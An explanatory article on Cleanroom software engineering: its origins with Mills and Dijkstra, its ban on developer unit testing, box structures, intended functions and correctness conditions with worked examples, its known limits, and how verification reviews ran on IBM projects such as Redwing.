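# Cleanroom software engineering: checking programs by reviewing arguments that they are correct

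## What Cleanroom is and why it dropped unit testing

Cleanroom software engineering is a way of developing software in which programmers never run the programs they write. They write down what each part of a program must do, then review as a team an argument that the part does it. A separate team runs the program for the first time, on test cases drawn at random to resemble real use. Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, devised the method with colleagues in the early 1980s. IBM, NASA and other organisations used it through the 1990s. It never became common practice, and the *Cleanroom Pamphlet*, a US defence publication, includes an article titled "Why Isn't Cleanroom the Universal Software Development Methodology?"

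Cleanroom makes sense only in contrast to the ordinary way of working, which a small example can illustrate. An online shop needs a program to calculate delivery charges. The *specification* is the statement of what the program must do, which anyone can use to judge whether the program is right: charge £4 on orders under £50, and nothing on the rest. The programmer makes delivery free on orders of "more than £50" instead of "£50 or more". That mistake in the program text is a *fault*. When a customer spends exactly £50 and is charged £4 for delivery, the wrong behaviour is a *failure*. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure, if nobody spends exactly £50. The Cleanroom literature often uses "error" for either, which causes some confusion.

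Programmers usually look for faults by *unit testing*, which means running small pieces of a program separately before joining them. The shop's programmer tries an order of £30 and an order of £80, sees the right charge both times, and stops testing. *Debugging* means finding and correcting the fault that caused a failure. When a charge turns out to be wrong, the programmer traces it to the words "more than" and changes them. *Defect density* is the number of faults, or of corrections, per thousand lines of code (KLOC), so six faults in a program of 3,000 lines is a density of two per KLOC. The figure depends heavily on when the counting starts and which lines are counted.

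### Where it came from

The starting point was *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969 in which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could be confident in a very large program. If a program has N components, and each is correct with probability p, the whole program works with a probability of at most p^N. For a hundred components at 99 percent each, that is about 37 percent. Each component therefore has to be almost certainly correct, and Dijkstra thought that testing could never provide that certainty, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any sample of them. Tests such as those with orders of £30 and £80 can reveal a fault, but they cannot show that none is left.

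The alternative was to prove from the program text that the program is correct. But proofs can grow much faster than programs, and Dijkstra's paper includes a calculation of how fast. A program that makes ten yes-or-no choices in a row has 2^10, or 1,024, routes through it. Following each route takes ten steps of reasoning, so following them all takes 10,240. The proof is much shorter if each choice is first worked out separately and then treated as a single action with a known effect. Working out a choice takes two steps, one for "yes" and one for "no", and combining the ten actions takes ten more, for a total of 30. For N choices, this reduces the number of steps from N × 2^N to 3N.

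The saving is available only if each choice has one way in and one way out, so that a reader can replace it by its effect. Programs of the time used an instruction called "goto" to jump freely from one place in the text to another, so they could not be broken up this way. Structured programming, as Dijkstra proposed it, meant building programs from a few regular forms that do one thing after another, choose between two things, or repeat a thing. Dijkstra acknowledged that the experiments behind the paper used small programs and that there was no experimental evidence yet for large ones.

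Mills worked in IBM's Federal Systems Division, whose customers included NASA and the US Air Force, and took up the part of Dijkstra's case that most of the industry ignored. Mills (1986) writes in *Structured Programming* that popular versions of the method kept the ban on jumps and the tidy page layout because these were easy to explain, but left out the proofs that the ban was meant to support. Mills added a mathematical idea. A program that finishes turns each starting state of the data into one final state, which is what mathematicians call a function. This is as true of a payroll program as of one that inverts matrices. Checking whether a program is correct then means checking whether two functions agree. An earlier IBM project was also encouraging. The company had delivered a structured system of about 85,000 lines to the *New York Times* in 1971, and about half of its modules turned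 out to be correct after their first clean compile (translation into machine instructions).

The name came from the factories that make computer chips, where filtered air keeps dust off the chips in the first place. Dyer and Mills (1981), in *Cleanroom Software Development*, a talk at a NASA workshop, explained that the main point was to "deny entry" to defects. Prowell, Trammell and colleagues (1999), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, the standard textbook, date the name to 1987, but the talk already used it. The main dates are these:

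- December 1981: Dyer and Mills present the method at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.
- February 1985: Selby, Basili and Baker (1985), in *Cleanroom Software Development*, report an experiment with student teams at the University of Maryland.
- Mid-1980s: Richard Linger of IBM manages what the textbook counts as the first Cleanroom project, a product that reorganises programs written in the business language COBOL.
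- September 1987: Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, describe the whole process for a wide readership.
- Late 1980s: NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory begins a series of Cleanroom projects.
- 1990: Linger sets up a Cleanroom centre inside IBM.
- November 1996: Linger and Trammell (1996), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering Reference Model*, set the method out as 14 processes, for a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University.
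- 1999: The textbook appears, with a dedication to Mills, who had died in 1996.

### The process in outline

A Cleanroom project begins with two specifications. The first defines what the program must do in every circumstance, including when a user enters invalid input. The second describes who will use the program and how often they will perform each action. Developers work from the first, and testers use both.

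A plan then divides the program into increments, which in the early IBM projects were typically 5,000 to 15,000 lines each. Each increment adds something a user can do and runs together with all the earlier ones, with placeholders for the parts not yet added. The first might only let users sign on, move between screens and sign off. According to the textbook, the advantage is that after the first increment a manager can know that a fifth of the system is completely finished, instead of guessing that the whole system is a fifth finished.

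A development team, usually of five to eight people, designs each increment in small steps and writes beside each piece of code what that piece should do. The team then holds a verification review, where the designer explains the reasoning and the team goes through a short list of fixed questions, called correctness conditions, about each piece. Everyone must agree on every answer. The team must verify any resulting change in another review.

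The increment then goes to a certification team, which runs it for the first time. The testers know how people will use the program but know nothing of its internal design. In a method called statistical usage testing, they pick test cases at random, in proportion to expected use, so that they can estimate how long the program will run before it fails. When it fails, they send it back and the developers correct the fault. If it fails too often, the testers stop, and the developers rework and verify the whole increment again.

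Cleanroom depends heavily on the specification. Mills and colleagues admit that specifications are often incomplete at the start of a project, so the method might seem not to apply. They answer that Cleanroom exposes the gaps early, whereas in trial-and-error development a gap in the specification looks like one more bug. That seems right, but the process is still limited by how well someone can say what they want.

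### Why developers may not run their own code

Mills's first objection to unit testing was that debugging adds new faults, though he conceded that a ban "seems strange" because debugging appears to be an easy way to remove most faults. A programmer fixing one failure looks only at the code around it, and is apt to replace a simple mistake with a deep one. Suppose the shop's programmer hears about the customer who paid £4 on a £50 order, and takes £4 off the invoice. The invoice is now right, but the part of the program that handles refunds still reads the original charge, so when the customer returns the goods it refunds £4 that the customer never paid. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, Linger describes such programs as "right in the small, wrong in the large". Linger also calls debugging the most error-prone process in software development, but gives no figures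 for this claim. For the narrower point that the worst faults usually came from fixes to other faults, Linger cites a 1984 IBM study by E. N. Adams.

The second objection was that private debugging destroys information. A programmer who finds twenty faults alone at a desk, and leaves five for the testers, has written a program with twenty-five faults and a record of five. Nobody else learns that the design was poor. Under Cleanroom rules every fault counts from the first execution onwards, and since the first execution belongs to another team, there is no private stage in which faults can vanish. (This also makes Cleanroom's defect densities hard to compare with anyone else's.)

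Dyer and Mills also worried about developers choosing their own tests. Those developers know which parts of the program must work to pass, and can leave the other parts unfinished or do them carelessly. If somebody else picks test cases at random, developers don't know in advance which parts will be tested.

Mills opposed letting programmers test their own code even after careful verification, though two checks would seem likely to catch more faults than one. He held that the mere prospect of unit testing invites programmers to depend on it, so they reason less carefully about whether their code is correct. This is plausible, but it is a claim about behaviour that Mills based on experience, and the case for a total ban rests on it more than on the mathematics. Mills did not expect reviewers to catch everything. He thought the faults they missed would mostly be simple blunders, which statistical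 testing finds easily.

### Inspecting code and checking an argument

Most code review, then and now, consists of reading a program and looking for something wrong with it. Suppose a colleague reads the delivery program this way and finds nothing. It is hard to say what this establishes, because there may have been nothing to find, or the colleague may have been thinking about foreign currencies and never considered an order of exactly £50. This kind of review has no clear stopping point, and finding nothing is evidence only against the faults the reviewer thought to look for.

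In a Cleanroom review, the author instead has to give reasons why the program meets its specification for every order a customer could place. The author might argue that the program correctly charges £4 for an order under £50, and correctly charges nothing for any other order because it is more than £50. This argument fails because an order that is not under £50 could be exactly £50. The reviewers can find the error without thinking of that case in advance, by checking whether each step follows from the one before. They can also finish the review, because the program has a limited number of pieces and each piece raises a limited number of questions, however many routes there are through the whole program.

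A missing step in the correctness argument counts against the author even when the code is right. Mills and colleagues concluded that when a program looks hard to verify, "it is the program that should be revised". Teams rewrote working designs just to simplify the argument that they were correct.

The contrast is not that sharp, because Cleanroom reviewers had the code in front of them while they followed the mostly spoken argument, and a good reviewer presumably did some of both. Everyone in the room may also miss a mistake in the argument. Even a perfect argument shows only that the program matches its specification. If the shop wanted free delivery for its regular customers but nobody wrote that down, this kind of review won't reveal it.

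The question has come back because AI systems now write code much faster than people can read it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) assumes that human review has become the bottleneck, and contrasts two jobs that a senior engineer might have. One is to search 5,000 lines of machine-written code for subtle flaws. The other is to read a 25-line specification and let a small trusted program check a formal proof that the code satisfies it. The second job takes Mills's idea further than Cleanroom did, because the engineer reads neither the code nor the argument that it is correct.

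Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, calls automated testing problematic when AI agents write both the program and its tests, which is close to Dyer and Mills's 1981 objection to developers choosing their own tests. Some teams have gone the opposite way from Cleanroom. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes a company where agents work from specifications and usage scenarios, writing code and running it until it passes, with no human review. This approach keeps Cleanroom's specification and something like its scenario testing, but it drops the review and brings back the cycle of running and repairing that Mills wanted to abolish.

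Cleanroom may suit machines better than it ever suited people. Laughing Meme's *Software Practices from the Scrap Heap?* (2026) raises the possibility that discarded methods, which assumed programmers of limitless patience, might be useful now that such programmers exist. Cleanroom required a lot of writing. On IBM's COBOL product, the specification was about four times as long as the design. An AI system can write that much and, if asked, can attach an argument for its correctness to every piece of code. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineers, recommends that developers demand that an AI state its assumptions and reasoning, back its claims with evidence they can verify, and deliver its work in pieces small enough for a person to review. Reviewers still have limited patience, however, and an AI system can also produce a fluent argument for code that is wrong.

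## Writing intended functions and checking code against them

A reviewer's chance of catching a bad argument depends partly on the argument's form. Cleanroom largely prescribes that form, from the description of the whole system down to a single loop.

### From behaviour to procedure

Cleanroom teams describe a system three times, in increasing detail, as a black box, a state box and a clear box. Together, these descriptions are called *box structures*. Linger illustrates them with a hand calculator. If someone presses Clear, 7, 1, 3, 6, the display shows 7136. If they press + before the 6, the display shows 6. The last key is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the keys before it.

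A *black box* describes a system purely in those terms. It is a rule that gives the response to any input, given everything that the user has entered so far:

(current input, input history) → response

A black box specification includes no memory or procedure, so the system's future users can check it without knowing how to program. But it has to cover every possible history of inputs, including histories with mistakes in them, and a history can be any length.

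Prowell and colleagues show how to manage this for a burglar alarm that has a Set button, a motion detector, and a keypad for a three-digit code. They list the possible histories in order of length and decide on a response to each. They stop extending a history if it could never happen, or if the alarm will behave from then on exactly as it does after a shorter history. Pressing Set twice, for example, leaves the alarm just as pressing it once does. The list ends at histories of five inputs, and every longer history turns out to be equivalent to one of nine short ones. The exercise also exposed gaps. The alarm started with seven written requirements, and the authors had to add seven more. One of the additions covers an owner who has typed part of the code when the detector goes off. (The owner has to press Clear and start again.)

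A *state box* replaces the history with stored data:

(current input, old data) → (response, new data)

To handle the 6, the calculator needs only the number on the display and a marker for whether the next digit starts a new number, not the whole history. A real calculator must also keep the 713 and the plus sign for later, but they don't affect how it handles the 6.

A *clear box* adds the procedure. When the user presses a digit d, the calculator checks the marker. If the digit starts a new number, the calculator sets the display to d and turns the marker off. Otherwise it sets the display to 10 × display + d, so pressing 6 when the display is 713 gives 7136.

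The team checks each box against the previous one by working backwards. For a state box, they work out how it would respond to each history and compare that with the black box. Suppose the designer had stored only the displayed number. The display shows 713 after Clear, 7, 1, 3, and also after the plus key is pressed next. The stored data would be the same in both cases, so the calculator would have to respond to the 6 in the same way. The black box requires two different responses, so the state box is wrong, and the team finds this out before anyone writes a procedure.

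For a clear box, the team works out how the procedure changes the stored data and what response it gives, then compares the result with the state box. This is usually the hardest of the checks, because procedures branch and loop. A clear box can also use a smaller component, specified only as a black box, for part of its work, and the developers then take that component through the same three stages.

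### Program functions and intended functions

The *program function* of a piece of code is the change the code actually makes to the data, which a reader can work out by reading the code. Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, defines it as a set of pairs, each made up of a starting state of the data and the final state the code produces from it. If the code never finishes from some starting state, the set has no pair for that state.

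Take three assignments in a row, where ":=" means "takes the value of":

```
x := y;  y := z;  z := x
```

If x, y and z start as 1, 2 and 3, they end as 2, 3 and 2. Whatever the starting values, the code swaps y and z and leaves the old value of y in x. A reader who has worked this out can remember that single change instead of the three steps. Even an operating system, which is meant to run forever, fits the definition if one treats it as an endless loop around a program that finishes.

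An *intended function* is the programmer's statement of the change that the code should make, written beside the code in ordinary English or mathematical notation. Suppose a programmer writes "swap y and z" beside the assignments `x := y; y := z; z := x`. A reviewer would see that the code also overwrites x, which is harmless if x is only scratch space but a fault if later code needs the old value. An intended function should therefore list every change that could affect later code and specify the starting states it applies to.

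The code is correct if the two functions agree for every permitted starting state. Some specifications accept more than one answer: a square root that has to be right to eight decimal places can have any digits after that. To cover such cases, Mills writes f for the program function and r for the set of all pairs that the specification accepts. The pairs that belong to both sets form f ∩ r, and the program is correct exactly when

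domain(f ∩ r) = domain(r)

where the domain is the set of starting states. In words, the program must end in an acceptable state from every starting state that the specification covers.

### The correctness conditions

Nobody can work out the program function of a large program in one step. The *correctness theorem*, which Prowell and colleagues credit to Linger, Mills and Witt's *Structured Programming: Theory and Practice* (1979), breaks the job into small conditions for each control structure. In the table below, f is the intended function of the whole structure, p is a true-or-false test, and g and h are the pieces of code inside the structure.

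| Structure | Correctness conditions, for every permitted starting state |
|---|---|
| Sequence: g, then h | Does g followed by h do f? |
| If p then g, else h | When p is true, does g do f? <br> When p is false, does h do f? |
| While p is true, repeat g | Does the loop always stop? <br> When p is true, does g followed by f do f? <br> When p is false, does doing nothing do f? |

The conditions for the sequence and the if-then-else follow the possible routes through the code. The loop needs more explanation, since "g followed by f" seems an odd thing to check. A loop that repeats g while p is true is equivalent to an if-then-else that does g and then starts the same loop again if p is true, and does nothing if p is false. If the loop does f, then f can replace "starts the same loop again", and the two conditions for the resulting if-then-else are the ones in the table.

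The termination condition makes this proof valid, even though it assumes that the loop does f in order to show that the loop does f. If p is false at the start, the loop goes round zero times, and doing nothing is correct by the condition for p false. If the loop goes round once, it does g and then goes round zero more times, which is already known to do f. By the condition for p true, g followed by f does f, so one round is also correct. Two rounds are g followed by a one-round case, and the same reasoning extends to any finite number of rounds. It does not extend to a loop that never stops. A loop that goes round forever changing nothing would satisfy the other two conditions for any intended function.

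All these conditions depend only on what g and h do, not on how they do it. A reviewer checking an outer structure can therefore use the intended function of an inner piece in place of its code. Linger calls this substitution the Axiom of Replacement. Whether the code does its intended function is a separate condition, which someone can check before or afterwards. This lets reviewers take the pieces in any order, and it lets a programmer rewrite one piece without invalidating the checks on the others, provided the new code does the same intended function. An incomplete intended function is dangerous, because the person checking the outer structure relies on it and never looks at the code underneath.

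### A fragment with five conditions

Linger gives a small example that sets w to the smaller of z and |x|, the absolute value of x. The intended functions are in square brackets, and y is a temporary variable.

```
[w becomes the smaller of z and |x|]
do
    [y becomes |x|]
    if x < 0 then y := -x else y := x

    [w becomes the smaller of z and y]
    if y < z then w := y else w := z
end
```

The fragment is a sequence of two if-then-else structures, so it has one condition for the sequence and two for each if-then-else:

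- **Sequence.** Suppose y becomes |x|, and then w becomes the smaller of z and y. Does w end up as the smaller of z and |x|? Yes, because y equals |x| by then and z has not changed.
- **x is below 0.** Does y := -x make y equal to |x|? Yes. If x is -5, y becomes 5.
- **x is 0 or more.** Does y := x make y equal to |x|? Yes, including when x is 0.
- **y is below z.** Does w := y make w the smaller of the two? Yes.
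- **y is equal to z or above it.** Does w := z make w the smaller of the two? Yes. If they are equal, either will do.

The reviewer checks the sequence without looking at either line of code. The two intended functions inside it are enough.

Suppose the author had typed "if x < z" in the last line instead of "if y < z". A tester who tried only positive values of x would never see a failure, because y and x are equal when x is positive. The reviewer has to decide whether w := y gives the smaller of z and y whenever x is below z. It doesn't if x is -5 and z is 3, because y is then 5 and the code sets w to 5 instead of 3. As with the £50 order, the reviewer finds the counterexample by trying to justify the step.

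This fragment has only four routes through it, so checking five conditions saves no work. The saving that Dijkstra calculated appears only in longer programs.

### A loop, and the same loop with a fault in it

Another of Linger's examples is a loop that starts with a whole number x that is not negative:

```
[if x is odd it becomes 1; if x is even it becomes 0]
while x > 1 do x := x - 2
```

An author who is unsure of the intended function can work through the loop by hand for a few starting values. From 7 the loop goes to 5, 3 and 1, then stops, and from 6 it goes to 4, 2 and 0. The author can guess the function from these examples, then prove it for every starting value by showing that the three conditions hold.

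Does the loop always stop? Yes, because x falls by 2 in every round and must eventually reach 1 or 0.

When x is greater than 1, subtracting 2 and then applying the intended function gives the right answer, because the intended function gives the same answer for x - 2 as for x. Subtracting 2 leaves an odd number odd and an even number even, and the result cannot be negative because x was at least 2.

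When x is not greater than 1, doing nothing is correct, because x can only be 0 or 1 and the intended function leaves both values unchanged.

Now change the test, or *guard*, from "x > 1" to "x > 0". The loop still always stops, and doing nothing is still right when the guard is false, since x can then only be 0. But the condition for a true guard fails at x = 1. The loop now subtracts 2 from 1, giving -1. Applying the intended function to -1 should then produce 1, but the function isn't defined for negative numbers. The program is therefore wrong for x = 1, where it stops at -1 instead of 1.

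The program is wrong for every odd starting value. For example, 7 now goes to 5, 3, 1 and then -1. The condition holds at 7, because subtracting 2 gives 5, and the right answer from 5 is still 1. It fails only at x = 1, which is where the error occurs for every odd starting value.

The result also depends on which inputs the author permits. Suppose the author had included negative numbers in the intended function, so that -1 should also become 1. The condition for a true guard would then hold at x = 1, because the intended function would turn -1 into 1. The reviewers would still find the fault, but in the condition for a false guard. When x is -1, the guard is false, and doing nothing leaves -1 where there should be 1. Linger's original loop would also be wrong under this intended function, for the same reason.

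### Fifteen conditions and no limit on the number of routes

Linger also gives a procedure that rearranges a queue of whole numbers so that the odd ones come before the even ones. The first loop empties the queue, moving each number to a queue of odds or a queue of evens. The second loop moves the odds back, and the third moves the evens back. The whole procedure is a sequence, and so is the body of each loop.

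| Structure | How many | Conditions each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| If-then-else | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| While loop | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 8 | | 15 |

The number of routes through the procedure grows with the length of the queue. For each number, the first loop takes either the odd branch or the even branch, so a queue of 20 numbers allows 2^20 routes, more than a million. A queue can be any length, so the number of routes has no limit. But the procedure's text always contains eight structures, so there are always 15 conditions to check.

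Every condition has to hold for every permitted starting state, and there are too many states for reviewers or testers to try one at a time. Reviewers therefore need a general reason that covers all the cases, such as "subtracting 2 leaves an odd number odd". Linger says that most conditions take only a few seconds to check. That is believable for conditions like these, though a reviewer can also accept a bad general reason in that time.

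### Hoare's method and loop invariants

Universities usually taught a different method, which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. In this *axiomatic* method, the author writes statements about the variables that are true at particular points in the program. The notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For a loop, the author has to find an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop begins and is still true after each round. When the loop stops, the invariant is true and the guard is false, and the desired result has to follow from those two facts.

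For the subtraction loop, let x₀ be the starting value of x. One invariant is "x is not negative and has the same parity as x₀". It is true at the start, when x equals x₀. Each round subtracts 2, and only when x is greater than 1, so the invariant stays true. When the loop stops, x is 0 or 1 and has the same parity as x₀. This is the same conclusion as before, and proving that the loop stops is again a separate step.

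Mills argued that functional verification is easier at this point because the loop's intended function already contains an invariant, so nobody has to invent one. If f is the intended function, then f(x) = f(x₀) is true before every round, meaning that the current value and the starting value have the same correct final answer. In the subtraction loop, this means that x and x₀ are both odd or both even.

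This saves less work than it seems to, because the intended function has to be right in the middle of the loop as well as at the beginning. Consider a program that adds up a list by setting a total to 0 and then adding one number per round. The intended function that works for the loop is "add the remaining numbers to the total". With "total becomes the sum of the list", the condition for a false guard fails, although the program is correct. When no numbers are left, the loop does nothing, so the total equals the sum only if it did already, and it doesn't in every starting state. Finding the intended function that works takes about as much thought as finding Hoare's invariant, "the total is the sum of the numbers so far".

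Even experts can make mistakes in this work. Prowell and colleagues work through a program that searches a sorted list for an employee's number by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The program starts a variable i at 0 and sets it to the number's position when it finds the number. The loop continues while i is 0 and the range is not empty. The loop's intended function is to set i to the position of a match within the range if there is one, and otherwise to leave i unchanged.

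Suppose i is 7, entry 7 does not match, and entry 9 is in the range and matches. The guard is false because i is not 0, so the loop does nothing, but the intended function requires i to become 9. Strictly, the condition for a false guard fails. The textbook's answer is that i must already have the right value because an earlier round set it. That is true of this program because i starts at 0 and only a match can change it. But the intended function does not include this invariant, which is a fact about the loop's history. Adding "provided that i is 0 or is already the position of a match in the range" would repair the proof without changing the program.

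### Whether it works for a million lines

Mills accepted that functional verification was harder to teach than the axiomatic method, but preferred it because it scales better to large programs. A proof in Hoare's style is about individual variables, and a large program has a great many of them but only one program function. Describing that function might take two lines of mathematics or a hundred pages of English, but the correctness conditions have the same form, so Linger calls them "scale-free".

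The conditions keep the same form as the functions get longer, but they become harder to check. Deciding whether g followed by h does f takes seconds when g is "y becomes |x|", but it is a different kind of task when g, h and f are each a long document in English. Mills and colleagues concede that people are more likely to make mistakes with 300 lines of English than with three lines of mathematics.

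They nevertheless write that the method "scales up to reasoning for million-line systems in top-level design". Their evidence is that people who designed very large systems this way seldom had to undo earlier decisions. This is a good sign for the designs, but it doesn't measure faults or show that anyone checked the conditions for a million lines of code. Both this article and Mills's article of the year before cite only one source for the claim, a 1984 piece in an IBM publication by Anthony Jordano about the software for something called DSM. The three Cleanroom projects that Mills and colleagues themselves describe had between 35,000 and 45,000 lines each. By 1996, the largest project mentioned in Linger and Trammell's overview of results was a 374,000-line operating system at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson.

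DSM was probably Data System Modernization, a US Air Force system for controlling satellites, although the matching initials are the only link. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, examined that system in 1989. According to its report *Military Space Operations*, the Air Force had delayed full operation from 1987 to the end of 1993. The system could not yet handle the whole satellite workload, or contact as many satellites at once as some control centres required. These are mostly capacity problems, and an intended function describes what happens to the data, not how fast. Even if it is the same system, they are therefore weak evidence against functional verification, though they also make DSM a poor example to cite in its favour.

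The claim is reasonable if it means that a team can use intended functions to check the top levels of a very large design, but almost no published evidence supports the stronger reading, that people can reliably verify a million lines of code this way.

### What the method handles badly

Functional verification depends on each piece of code changing only what its intended function mentions. Pointers can break this rule. A *pointer* is a variable that holds the location of other data, and pointers let a program have two names for the same storage, which is called *aliasing*. Suppose that y and z in Linger's fragment are two names for one location. If x is 5 and z is 3, then setting y to |x| also changes z to 5, and w ends up as 5 instead of 3. All five conditions still look correct on the page, but the statement "z has not changed" is false, and a reviewer is unlikely to question it.

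Arrays, which are numbered lists of storage locations, cause similar trouble. Mills pointed out that to check an assignment such as x[i] := y[j + k], a reviewer has to find the last assignments to i, j and k and make sure that the positions exist. If the program later reads x[m], the reviewer has to check whether m could equal i. Mills compared arrays to the "goto" instruction because a program can use them to jump anywhere in the data. He proposed designing programs without either and storing data in sets, stacks and queues instead. A stack gives access only to the item on top, so the reviewer doesn't have to keep track of positions. IBM's team showed that this approach is possible by designing its COBOL product without arrays or pointers. Mills admitted that designing this way takes more thought, and few programmers have adopted it.

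*Concurrency*, where several parts of a program run at the same time, is a deeper problem. The Axiom of Replacement no longer works, because what a piece of code does depends on what else happens while it is running. Suppose two parts each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0. Each is correct by itself, and if one runs after the other, the counter ends at 2. But if both read the counter before either writes to it, both write 1 and one addition is lost. Prowell and colleagues allow concurrent structures in a clear box, but their table of correctness questions has no entry for them.

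Computer integers also have a limited range, unlike those in ordinary arithmetic. A common type runs from -2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If x has the lowest value, -x is one more than the highest, and on most machines the result wraps round to the same negative number. The condition in Linger's fragment that looks safest, that y := -x makes y equal to |x| when x is below 0, therefore fails for one value of x out of about four billion. The textbook's search program has the same weakness, because it finds the middle of a range by adding the two ends and dividing by 2, and the sum can be too large to store. With integers that stop at 32,767, this can happen in a list of 20,000 entries.

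Mills was aware of the problem, and wrote that software has to deal with the operations that computers really perform, including overflow and rounding. The theorem allows for this. The author can limit the intended function to values of x that are safe to negate, and the reviewers can then check that the rest of the program never supplies any others. But they have to remember to do this, and people naturally reason about numbers as if they never overflowed or needed rounding.

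Intended functions may also be wrong or incomplete, and some omissions are easy to miss. The textbook's search program works only on a sorted list. The text introducing the program states this requirement, but the intended function doesn't. Reviewers of the search program can assume the list is sorted, but reviewers of another program that uses the search program will see only its intended function and have no reason to check that the list is sorted.

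Programmers can also defeat the method by writing the intended function last. If they derive it from finished code, it will include any faults as intended behavior, and all the conditions for that piece will hold. Reviewers should then notice a problem one level up, where the piece has to combine with others to do something larger. The top-level specification has no level above it, so it has to be compared with what people need. Mills thought this was harder than writing software that works and hoping it will satisfy its users.

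## Running a verification review

To run a review, a team has to know the correctness conditions and decide who attends, what they read beforehand and what happens when someone says a condition is not met. The fullest account comes from Redwing, IBM's internal name for a product that predicts and prevents operating problems on its mainframe computers. *A Recent Cleanroom Success Story* (Hausler, 1992) describes how about 50 people, nearly all of them new to Cleanroom, wrote its 107,000 lines of code.

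### Before the meeting

The author supplies the specification and the design or code, with an intended function beside each control structure. Linger and Trammell expect developers to check the conditions themselves first, so few faults reach the team. They also leave style and clarity to earlier reviews, so the verification review deals only with correctness.

On Redwing, reviewers received the material at least 48 hours before the meeting and had to read it in advance. A moderator, usually one of the few people with Cleanroom experience, made sure the meeting followed the procedure and someone recorded every issue. The author led the team through the code. The leader of the author's team attended as "key reviewer" because that person understood the whole component. Most of the others worked on code that exchanged data with the code under review, so they had reason to care whether its intended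 functions were complete.

The first designs were not ready for verification review because their intended functions described normal operation precisely but left out errors and unexpected input. The delivery program would have a similar gap if its intended function gave the charge for every order total but did not cover an order whose total was missing. Reviewers could not tell whether the code handled that case correctly, because nobody had decided what it should do.

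Redwing's managers therefore arranged a demonstration. A senior programmer prepared a real design, and a team of five reviewed it while about 45 colleagues followed along on their own copies. The design failed the review after three hours. Most of the audience had expected it to pass, and the number of changes it needed surprised them even more. Hausler thought the demonstration taught the project's staff what a review required more effectively than anything else.

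### In the meeting

The team takes one control structure at a time. Members read the code, work out what it does, and answer each correctness condition before going on to the next. Suppose the delivery program contains this:

```
[charge becomes 0 if total is 50 or more, otherwise 4]
if total > 50 then charge := 0 else charge := 4
```

Everyone agrees that `charge := 0` is right when the total is above 50. They then check whether `charge := 4` is right for every other total, and one reviewer says it is wrong for an order of exactly £50.

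Linger requires every team member to agree on every condition, and argues that a fault can then survive only if all of them get the same condition wrong. How likely that is depends on how independently they think. The team also shares responsibility, so a fault found later is the team's failure, not the author's. In the *Cleanroom Pamphlet*, engineers on a US Army project said that sharing responsibility stopped the finger-pointing of earlier projects and let even people with clashing personalities work together.

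The team records every fault, problem and suggested improvement in a report, and assigns the corrections. Linger and Trammell list four ways for a review to end:

- The team finds no faults.
- The team finds faults, which the developers correct and the team verifies again.
- The intended functions, or the black box or state box, are too weak to check anything against, so someone has to rewrite them before verification can continue.
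- The faults are so numerous or serious that the team stops and the developers redesign the increment.

In the delivery program, the author changes ">" to ">=". The team has to check both conditions again, because both depend on that test. In theory, the checks on the surrounding code still hold, since the intended function has not changed. But Linger and Trammell want the team to verify a correction in its full context, in case it has side effects. This seems sensible, because intended functions are often incomplete.

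The team in a verification review has to confirm that each condition holds, whereas the team in a Fagan inspection, the formal code review that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, reads the program to find faults.

### Rewriting code that is hard to verify

When reviewers cannot tell whether a condition holds, the author has to rewrite the code, not explain it at greater length. Suppose the shop also gives its members free delivery, and a programmer adds this in stages:

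```
charge := 4
if total >= 50 then charge := 0
if member then charge := charge - 4
if charge < 0 then charge := 0
```

The code is correct. But it has seven conditions, one for the sequence and two for each "if", and the reviewers have to follow a charge that is briefly minus £4 when a member spends £50 or more. The same program can have two conditions:

```
[charge becomes 0 if member or total is 50 or more, otherwise 4]
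if member or total >= 50 then charge := 0 else charge := 4
```

Programmers then think about the argument while choosing the code, a habit Linger and Trammell call "writing for verification." Hausler, Linger and Trammell write in the *Cleanroom Pamphlet* that experienced teams use only patterns they know how to verify, and can reuse the argument when a pattern recurs.

The code may also get shorter. According to the same article, an outside estimate put the prototype of IBM's COBOL product at 100,000 lines, but the team wrote it in 20,000. This is only one estimate and may have been a bad one, but a team that keeps removing special cases would plausibly write less code. The code presumably loses some speed, since the fastest way to do something is not always the easiest to explain.

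### Choices for the team

**Spoken or written arguments.** Most teams argue aloud. For software on which lives or missions depend, Linger suggests written proofs, which the team also reviews. Speaking is much quicker, and anyone who doubts a step can interrupt. But the report of a spoken review lists the faults and not why the team accepted each step, so if a fault appears a year later, nobody can find the step that was wrong.

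**Team size.** Most of the projects Linger describes had teams of four to eleven people. Redwing divided its eight components among teams of one to five developers, each with an architect and a tester as well. Including a tester is in some tension with the principle that testers should know nothing of the internal design. In a small team everyone can read everything, and Hausler reports that nobody on Redwing was indispensable, because colleagues knew each other's code. An extra reviewer may notice something the others missed, but adds an hour of work for every hour of meeting.

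**How much of the method to adopt.** Hausler, Linger and Trammell recommend that most organisations adopt Cleanroom in stages. For verification, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Introductory | Reads each control structure, works out what it does, and compares that with an intended function written mostly in English |
| Full | Also answers the correctness conditions one by one, as a spoken proof |
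| Advanced | Also writes out proofs for critical functions, and adds proof rules for its own programming language and type of application |

Redwing used the introductory version of most practices, largely because it chose Cleanroom late. By then the deadline was set, the ordinary IBM specification was almost finished, and the testers did not think they could learn statistical testing in time for the first increment. But the project used the full version of verification for every line of code, and an experienced person attended every review of the first increment. Testing later found 2.6 errors per thousand lines.

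Starting at the introductory level lets people learn while they deliver something. But an organisation may keep the easy parts and drop the proofs, as Mills thought the industry had done with structured programming. Redwing avoided this, but three of its people had used Cleanroom before. With hindsight, Hausler would have chosen the process earlier, run a trial project of a month or two, and employed a full-time consultant.

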